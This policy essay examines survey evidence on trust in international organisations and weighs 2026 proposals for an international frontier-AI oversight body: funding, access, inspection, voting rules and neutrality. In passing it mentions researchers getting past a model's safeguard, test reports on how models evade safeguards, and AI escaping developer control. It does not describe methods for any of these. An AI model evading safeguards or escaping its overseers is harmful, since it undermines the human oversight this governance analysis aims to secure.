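The IMF had the highest average expert authority of the nine secretariats. But when Custer, Heinzel and colleagues asked people in low- and middle-income countries to rate the legitimacy of the organisations they dealt with, the IMF came sixth from the bottom of 32 (*Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*). The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough. Still, a finance official could easily take the IMF's forecasts seriously and resent the way it makes decisions.

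Custer and colleagues ran their survey in 2024 in 148 countries and semi-autonomous territories. They approached ministers, civil servants, campaigners, journalists, academics and business people, and about 2,000 completed the experiment. Each respondent read descriptions of two imaginary aid organisations whose features varied at random, then rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much confidence they would have in each. These are the results for confidence in the organisations' procedures:

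| Feature of the imaginary organisation | Approximate gain in confidence |
|---|---|
| It consults affected people or civil society | 0.39 |
| It must investigate complaints about violations of people's rights | 0.36 |
| It publishes information on its projects | 0.34 |
| The respondent's country has a seat on the board and an equal vote | 0.26 |
| The respondent's country has a seat but fewer votes than powerful members | 0.13 |
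| Many staff come from the respondent's country | 0.15 |
| The head comes from the respondent's country | Not significant |
| The same rules decide how much money every country can receive | Not significant |

The last row comes closest to testing impartiality, and its result matches the survey of ministry officials. People may have doubted that any organisation would apply the same rules to everyone. Some may have hoped for special treatment, or thought it unfair to judge a very poor country by the same rules as a richer one. The features that increased confidence mostly gave people a way to be heard or to check what the organisation was doing.

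The groups differed in how much they valued these features. A duty to investigate complaints raised confidence by 21.6% among civil society respondents but only 9.1% among government officials. Government officials cared more about having people from their own country on the staff. Respondents in democracies and autocracies gave very similar answers.

It is less clear that reforms improve the reputation of real organisations. Custer and colleagues compared ratings of 23 and found that only participation was significantly associated with legitimacy. People rated a fully participatory organisation about 10.6% higher than one that excluded outsiders. The researchers suggest that unpopular organisations may reform more, that people may not hear about the reforms, or that the benefit may fade. Only 4.3% of those who received the invitation answered the experimental questions, so the respondents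 may have been unusually interested in international organisations.

### Citizens prefer organisations that share their politics

Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed 12,821 people in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States in late 2022 for *Ideology and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2024). Respondents placed themselves and four organisations on two scales, one running from left to right and the other from support for environmental protection, free migration and personal choice to support for economic growth, restricted migration and traditional roles. They also rated their confidence in each organisation from 0 to 10.

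On average, people saw the United Nations and the WHO as further left and more socially liberal than the IMF and the World Bank. They had more confidence in an organisation when they thought its politics were close to their own. Adding these perceptions to the statistical model raised the share of variation in confidence that it explained from 5% to 11%.

The pattern was much weaker in Indonesia, where parties divide more over the role of Islam than along left-right lines. Indonesians on average placed all four organisations on the right, while Americans placed them on the left. An organisation that tried to look more moderate to Americans could therefore look even more partisan to Indonesians.

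Ecker-Ehrhardt and colleagues also described imaginary organisations for migration, trade, climate change and peace-building. One version of the climate organisation, for example, would rely mainly on business innovation and another on government regulation. Right-wing descriptions appealed more to people on the right in all four fields, as expected, but left-wing descriptions made no measurable difference to how left- and right-leaning people judged an organisation. The researchers attribute this difference to people's existing assumptions, and many respondents may have expected any new international organisation to lean left.

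### How people react to a great power in charge

People can also lose confidence in an organisation simply because a citizen of a great power leads it. *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) tested the effect of Chinese and American leadership of the United Nations on representative samples in Brazil, where people are relatively friendly to China, and France, where they are more sceptical. Both Chinese and American leadership made the organisation seem less legitimate, though the researchers had not expected this of American leadership. Arias (2025) wrote that the effect was much larger for China, and that people saw the organisation as captured by the interests of great powers.

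Arias and Hulvey found little influence to justify this suspicion. They analysed 12,481 projects from 11 United Nations agencies between 1988 and 2022, and found that the election of a Chinese head had little effect on how much money went to China's friends or rivals. In a separate experiment, agency staff did not change their decisions to suit a leader's nationality or stated preferences. However, these tests concern where agencies spend money, so they do not rule out a head softening a report, as critics of the WHO feared.

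Even citizens of the dominant country may dislike its dominance. Brutger's experiment in *At What Cost?* found that American liberals disliked hearing about American dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair. *Developing Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, by McDowell and Gueorguiev, found that people in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey were more supportive of taking part in the IMF when developing countries had more say in it. They may have wanted more power for countries like their own rather than strict equality.

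Political leaders influence these opinions too. *Legitimacy Politics* reviews evidence that citizens adjust their view of an organisation when prominent people publicly praise or criticise it. But an attack from abroad can backfire. Ahn found in South Korea that when foreign leaders attacked the World Trade Organization to undermine trade relations, people became more hostile to those leaders and saw the organisation as more legitimate. Once South Korean leaders responded, only the government's supporters reacted this way, while opposition supporters saw the organisation as less legitimate.

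### Different work needs different trust

These results are less contradictory than they look, because a biased adviser can still give good advice. Suppose an official in Paraguay wants to know how to manage the national debt. The IMF may lend more generously to American allies, but this does not make its advice on debt wrong. She can also compare that advice with other advice and use only the parts that suit her. It therefore makes sense for her to ask mainly whether the adviser is competent.

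An inspectorate's findings are different, because bias would affect the facts the reader wants to know. Other governments usually can't repeat the inspection, so they have to consider whether the inspectors wanted a particular answer. The inspected government also has to let the inspectors in, and it may refuse even honest ones for fear of how others will use their report.

Technical standards fall somewhere in between. Impartiality matters more when users cannot check for themselves whether a standard favours someone or contains a hidden weakness. For most standards, it is enough that a company can test whether equipment works together, whoever wrote the specification. But a company could not test Dual EC for a hidden key in the same way.

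Partiality is even more dangerous when a body can enforce its rules. People are drawn to an effective adviser even if they think it favours someone else. But a government that believes a regulator serves its rival has more reason to fear an effective regulator than a clumsy one. Better inspectors, more data and stronger penalties would then increase the government's resistance instead of the regulator's authority. Iran, for example, fears that inspections could help its enemies.

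Surveys of routine work can also miss the decisions that matter most. Suppose a secretariat handles 100 cases a year, each from a different country, and gives way to a powerful member in two of them. If officials judge it by their own cases, 98% will call it fair, and they will be right about what happened to them. A government that expects to be in one of the other two cases will learn almost nothing from this rating. Stone's argument about powerful states applies here too, and an average across many officials cannot refute it.

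The audiences also differ. Tallberg and Verhaegen compared elites with ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found a clear gap in how legitimate the two groups considered six international organisations. Ministry officials often need an organisation's help, while most citizens never deal with it directly and rely more on politics and the news to judge it. A rival government that knows the evidence well may still accuse the organisation of bias to delay an inspection or win a concession, so its public complaints do not necessarily reveal what it believes.

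### What surveys cannot show about a regulator with coercive powers

None of these surveys covered a body that could enter a laboratory against a government's wishes or order a company to stop work. The closest comparison is the IMF's loan conditions, which governments accept because they want the money. The 121-country survey suggests that officials may defer to a coercive lender that seems effective, but that does not mean they would let an equally effective inspector into a weapons laboratory.

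The respondents also risked nothing by expressing confidence in an imaginary organisation, while obeying a real one could mean giving up a military advantage or an important industry. People might overstate how willing they would be to obey, or underestimate how willing they would be to accept an unwelcome decision after a proper hearing. Surveys taken before any such decision can't show which is true.

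An average can also hide the views of the powerful states whose cooperation a regulator needs. A regulator could have the confidence of 140 governments and still fail because one such state refused to cooperate. Custer and colleagues had only 12 respondents in China and six in Russia, and did not survey the United States because they studied low- and middle-income countries. Liese and colleagues questioned officials responsible for agriculture and finance, who would have little say over whether to admit inspectors to a military site.

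A more useful study would survey the same officials before and after a body ruled against their country, and compare them with officials in countries that benefited and countries that were not involved. This would show whether earlier trust survives a loss. But the leaders who decide whether a great power will comply are unlikely to answer a questionnaire honestly, or at all. Governments' actions when inspectors reached unwelcome conclusions about Iraq, Syria and Iran are better evidence about these leaders, though there are only a few such cases.

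## A possible international body for frontier AI

By late 2026, at least five plans for a new body on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) were competing for support. Under most of them, the body would set safety standards, arrange independent tests or collect reports of serious incidents. The plans were much vaguer about who would fund the body, host it, choose its head, let it examine models and make its decisions, although disputes at older organisations were mostly about these matters.

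| Plan | Who pays | Where it sits | Who chooses the head | How it gets access to models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Governments, with the United States leading and China a member |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | AI companies | Presumably the United States | Not reported | Companies volunteer their models, and may later need a pass to sell in the United States | A board with a majority of independent experts, under US oversight |
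| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not reported | Shanghai | Not reported | Not reported | Member governments, by a rule not reported |
| Call by 22 leaders, September 2026 | Left open | Possibly the United Nations | Left open | Companies give independent evaluators enough access | Left for UN members to negotiate |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

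### The American plans and China's

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a forum where governments would develop safety tests, exchange information on risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. China's terms would be much like those it has at the World Bank, where the president has always been an American. Beijing seems unlikely to accept such terms for a technology in which it is the United States' main competitor.

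Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan in July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

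The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former American telecoms regulator, warned that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had ruled out anything like the Food and Drug Administration.

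Hassabis does say who would fund the body, but the funders would be the companies it judges. A board with a majority of independent experts would reduce that problem. It would not limit the influence of the American government, which would supervise the body and could restrict exports whatever the board decided. TechCentral objected that African governments would have no voice in a body that controlled which models reached their markets. Hassabis also doesn't explain how he would get Chinese developers to submit their models, since exclusion from the American market is a weak threat to a company that lets anyone download its model.

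China has gone further than any other government by founding an organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. The announcement gave no starting date, budget or voting rule, and governments normally have to ratify such agreements after signing. At that point, WAICO therefore had only a signed agreement and a headquarters city. The agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and they do not commit WAICO to inspecting anything.

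President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Kazakh president praised China's leadership, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. American researchers were less enthusiastic, with Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describing it in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative set of institutions.

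A week after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposed a design for WAICO in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). It would have binding safety standards, specialist committees, equal votes for all states in the main assembly, and a fund through which advanced members would pay for technology transfer. Huang warns that differing interests have often deadlocked the IAEA, so he would begin with a broad treaty and add stricter protocols as members agreed to them. Equal votes would give poorer countries more say than they have at the World Bank. But if China became the fund's largest contributor, a suspicious American would expect the recipients to vote with China, much as researchers found that the World Bank lent more to countries that voted with the United States.

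### The call by 22 leaders and the scientists' letter

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre took a different approach on 21 September 2026, gathering signatures from governments that mostly use frontier AI rather than build it. The initiative launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission.

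The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory tests before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when a model crossed defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their text creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

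The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre looked to the G7 and to Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Leaving the options open may have helped to collect signatures, but it also postponed the decision about who would control the institution.

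Guterres welcomed the call, but Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" the day after the launch. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the speed of AI progress did not justify constraining it with new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. The same article, which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had proposed a global body for "technology stability".

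On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower role. It would oversee standards for containing AI models capable of hacking, and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. The scientists wanted developers to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks at first. Four days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's own AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Her view suggests that even a government friendly to regulation might see little need for another regulator.

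Third countries have generally avoided choosing between the plans. Within three months in 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, signed the WAICO agreement, and endorsed the Finnish–Norwegian call. Its government seems to want whatever each group can offer. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that only inspected models would therefore offer many governments little of what they want most.

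### Paris and Bridgetown

French President Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the September call, held a meeting on 9 November. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the discussion but were not on that list.

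The signatories promised a common testing framework that would build on the work of the existing network of national institutes, and a public repository for non-sensitive results. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on testing but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

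Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Macron said by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Guterres asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year, with independent oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a weaker request, for members only to "begin discussions". Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take the proposal further.

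The requests had become more modest since September, when leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution. This may be good tactics, because Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that American officials will at least discuss shared tests, even though their president has rejected global control. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

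### The American export restrictions of June 2026

Under any of these plans, there would be little to inspect if the countries that host the developers withheld their models. The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly that could happen. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around a safeguard in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they had only asked it to read some software and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

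On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everybody, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, lost it within days.

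On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July after an 18-day absence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

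The order did not single out foreign testers, and a government that believes a model can break into its computer systems has a reasonable case for acting quickly. But an international test team with a single foreign member would have lost that member on 12 June and the model a day later. American officials could have ended an inspection without intending to. They could also end one deliberately and give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. The September request to keep new models from the British institute raised the same difficulty with a close ally.

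### Why an AI model is harder to inspect than uranium

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the physical side of the industry is quite easy to monitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has six to 59. Training a frontier model also requires enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. Belfield proposes an agency that would certify national regulators, backed by a chip agreement barring states without a certified regulator from importing the most advanced chips.

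Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI model is, whereas inspectors can measure whether uranium is 60% enriched and a second laboratory will get much the same answer. Belfield describes thresholds based on computing power, such as 10^26 calculations for training a model, about five times his figure for GPT-4. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training begins. But if better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall below the threshold. Belfield says his plans would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on huge amounts of computing.

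The alternative is a threshold based on what the model can do, which leaves more to the testers' judgement. Suppose members agree to meet whenever a model completes at least 20 of 40 difficult hacking tasks. A model completes 19 in the first week of testing and 22 in the second, after the testers improve their instructions to it. Both results are honest, but only the second requires a meeting. Whoever decides how long testing lasts therefore has a good deal of influence over the result, and a government that dislikes the outcome can plausibly say that the testers stopped too early or too late.

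Test results themselves are also sensitive. A report explaining how a model evaded its safeguards could help criminals do the same, and a report on its hacking skills could help rival intelligence agencies work out what the host country could do with it. The American and Chinese governments would have a fear similar to Iran's, that inspectors' information might help their enemies. Developers have had another reason for caution since June, when a report about one safeguard led their government to shut the product down.

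The companies hold most of the expertise as well. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", as quoted in IPS Journal. The warning is fair, but it can also be used to argue for leaving everything to the companies. An international body would have to recruit many of its testers from the few laboratories that build frontier models, and those testers might later want to return. Their attachment to a former employer could matter more than their nationality.

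Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, expects inspectors to face a "last mile" problem. Even if they can follow the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, it would be much harder to follow the top 1,000, or to discover that a company had turned off a safety feature because it was slowing down research. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. By contrast, Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows.

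### Design choices and what each would cost

The founders of a new body could try to limit the kinds of influence that governments have had over other bodies, for example by pooling contributions and capping each one. With a 10% cap, the largest contributor could take away a tenth of the budget by leaving, compared with the 22% that the United States paid at the OPCW when it had José Bustani dismissed. The same cap should apply to companies if they pay too. However, a cap would not guarantee access to models. A dozen rich governments could easily pay for an institute like Britain's, but it still could not get access to a model that its host government had put under export control.

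A single long term for the head would remove the temptation to please members before a reappointment. The head would also have to be barred from seeking another international post for some years, as Rafael Grossi's campaign to lead the UN shows. But members would be stuck with a bad choice for perhaps seven years, in a field that changes every few months. They would need a way to dismiss an incompetent head, which a determined majority could misuse. A sensible compromise would be to allow dismissal only for grave misconduct and after a fair hearing, the test the judges applied in Bustani's case.

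Test teams of mixed nationality would make it harder for one country's staff to bias a result unnoticed. If Chinese, American and Brazilian testers all signed a report on an American model, the Chinese government would find it difficult to call the report a whitewash. The security objection is serious, because the American government would hardly want Chinese officials to examine a model that can find unknown flaws in American software. Testers could work on the developer's premises, without being able to copy the model, but they would still learn what it can do. The first mixed teams would therefore probably have to leave out either Chinese or American testers for the most sensitive subjects, even though mixed teams would be most useful there.

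Publishing its methods would let outsiders check how the body reached a score. But developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen, and some questions about biology or hacking would be dangerous to publish. The body could announce the subjects, scoring rules and length of each test in advance, keep the questions secret, and give sealed copies to several governments. Once it retired a set of questions, outsiders could check them against the sealed copies to confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results. The most dangerous questions would have to stay sealed, so outsiders would always have to take some findings partly on trust.

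Letting experts publish a dissent, together with the majority's reply, might have spared the OPCW much of the trouble over the Douma leaks. But governments could then quote dissents against findings they disliked, and a state could even nominate an expert it expected to dissent. Requiring technical reasons would limit this, because a good reply makes a weak argument look worse. The risk seems worth taking, since experts who can't publish a disagreement may leak it.

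The last choice is to separate findings from sanctions, so that experts report what a model can do and governments decide how to respond. The IAEA already works roughly like this, but Iran still blames its staff for what governments did with their reports. Separation therefore protects the experts' work better than their reputation. Wheeler's criticism of voluntary standards also applies, since companies may ignore a body that never penalises anyone.

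Each government would also have to choose someone to represent it. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, points out that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, works because its members do much the same job at home. There is no equivalent job in AI. If one country sent a trade minister, another an intelligence officer and a third a computer scientist, they might disagree about the purpose of a finding before they even considered whether it was correct.

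### Three voting rules and the vote on Iran

The IAEA's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 shows how much depends on the voting rule. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* cites an official tally of 23 votes in favour on the 35-member Board. China, Niger and Russia opposed the referral, according to Reuters. Eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it was in arrears.

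If a resolution needs only more votes for than against, this one passes easily, with 88% of the 26 votes cast. If it needs two-thirds of all 35 members, it requires 24 votes and fails by one. If China and Russia must both agree, it fails however many others support it. The earlier resolutions on Iran give the same pattern:

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | More for than against | Two-thirds of all 35 members | China and Russia must agree |
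|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Passes | Fails by 5 | Fails |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Passes | Fails by 5 | Fails |
| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Passes | Fails by 3 | Fails |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Passes | Fails by 1 | Fails |

Under the two-thirds rule, abstaining or failing to pay dues has the same effect as voting against. If the rule had counted only the 34 members entitled to vote in September, 23 votes would have been just enough. A body that adopted such a rule would need to decide in advance whether members in arrears count, or a government could help block a decision by not paying.

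The former OECD official suggests another model, the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which technical staff assess each country and members approve the assessment by consensus minus one. The country under assessment can't block the text alone, but it can with one ally. By this rule, all four resolutions on Iran would have failed, because each had three votes against it.

These results hold only if governments would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely. Eight states could abstain in September knowing that this would not stop the resolution. If their abstentions had counted against it, its sponsors would have pressed them harder, and some of the eight might have given in.

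A voting rule that requires more members to agree makes decisions easier to accept, because more of the members bound by them have agreed to them, but it also makes decisions rarer. Suppose an AI body finds ten dangerous models, of which five are American, four Chinese and one from elsewhere. If the United States and China can each veto penalties against their own developers, and always do, the body can act on only one model. Under a simple majority, it could act on all ten as long as both countries stayed. If the United States left after the first vote against one of its developers, and its models were no longer subject to the body's decisions, the body could act on five, or on only one if China also left.

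A body under majority rule could therefore end up no more able to act than one with a veto, and it would know less. A body whose members can veto penalties but not publication would still examine all ten models and publish its findings, and governments and customers could then respond on their own. This arrangement would disappoint anyone who wants a regulator, and a power that objected to the publicity might leave anyway. It still seems the better starting point for AI, because access matters so much and both hosts can withdraw it.

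A permissive rule at one stage also helps little if the next stage has a veto, as the Security Council did in Iran's case. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Council "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### Whether a neutral body is possible while Washington and Beijing compete

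Sceptics doubt that any such rules could make the body neutral. The two governments with the most to lose would have to agree to the rules, and either could stop cooperating when a finding hurt its interests. Chatham House calls even minimal global monitoring a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies. Each side would also have grounds for suspicion from the start, because almost every decision the body might make, from which abilities count as dangerous to whether models may be open, would favour one country's industry over the other's.

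Brundage adds that neutrality might not be enough even if the founders achieved it. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. Inspectors had established most of the facts, but the governments involved wanted incompatible things.

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for an international AI body than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that rivals can cooperate. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, notes that in 1953 an agreement on nuclear inspections looked as hopeless as one on AI does now, because Washington and Moscow held nearly all the capability and distrusted each other. Four years later they had helped to found the IAEA. But the agency mainly inspected other countries, and neither power had to open its weapons programme to it. An AI agency on those terms would examine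 every country except the two whose models matter most, and governments in Africa or Latin America would have good reason to call it unfair.

A better reply is that some dangers threaten both powers equally. Neither gains if an AI system escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, and Brundage thinks the world could agree on minimum standards for such cases. The scientists' plan fits this argument. Inspectors can check whether the computers used for a dangerous test are connected to the internet, and they needn't learn much about what the model can do. This check also requires far less judgement than deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Containment would be a modest subject for a new agency, but inspectors could build a track record on it before being asked to make more contentious decisions.

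Accascina would also start small, with a UN evaluation unit that invited companies to extend the voluntary agreements they already have with the British and American institutes. He argues that companies would like the whole world to trust them, not only Washington and London. He may be right, but the events of June and September suggest that the companies' government makes the final decision.

Other proposals rely on pressure, which might bring in reluctant participants. Belfield would use access to chips, and Macron would use access to markets. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so China would probably see Belfield's agreement as American export controls under another name. He also suggests that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, which would make the agency's claim to neutrality even harder to believe. Market access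 is a fairer tool because the European Union, India or Brazil could apply the same condition to American and Chinese models, though it would work less well against models that anyone can download.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Wyckoff et al., 2025) argues for a distributed network of institutions instead of a central body, on the grounds that a network can respond to AI's rapid progress. The United States and China would not need to agree on a host country or a leader, and the network would survive if one of them left. But each government could cite whichever institution gave the answer it wanted. If two institutes tested the same downloadable model by an agreed method, governments could at least compare the results.

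The two rivals may not need a neutral inspector to check on each other. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, they sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. Each side trusted its own inspectors, so they did not have to be impartial. The same arrangement could work for data centres if both governments could protect their commercial and military secrets. It would do little for countries such as Kenya or Norway, because they could not send their own inspectors and would have to rely on what the two powers reported, and both powers have reasons to keep each other's secrets.
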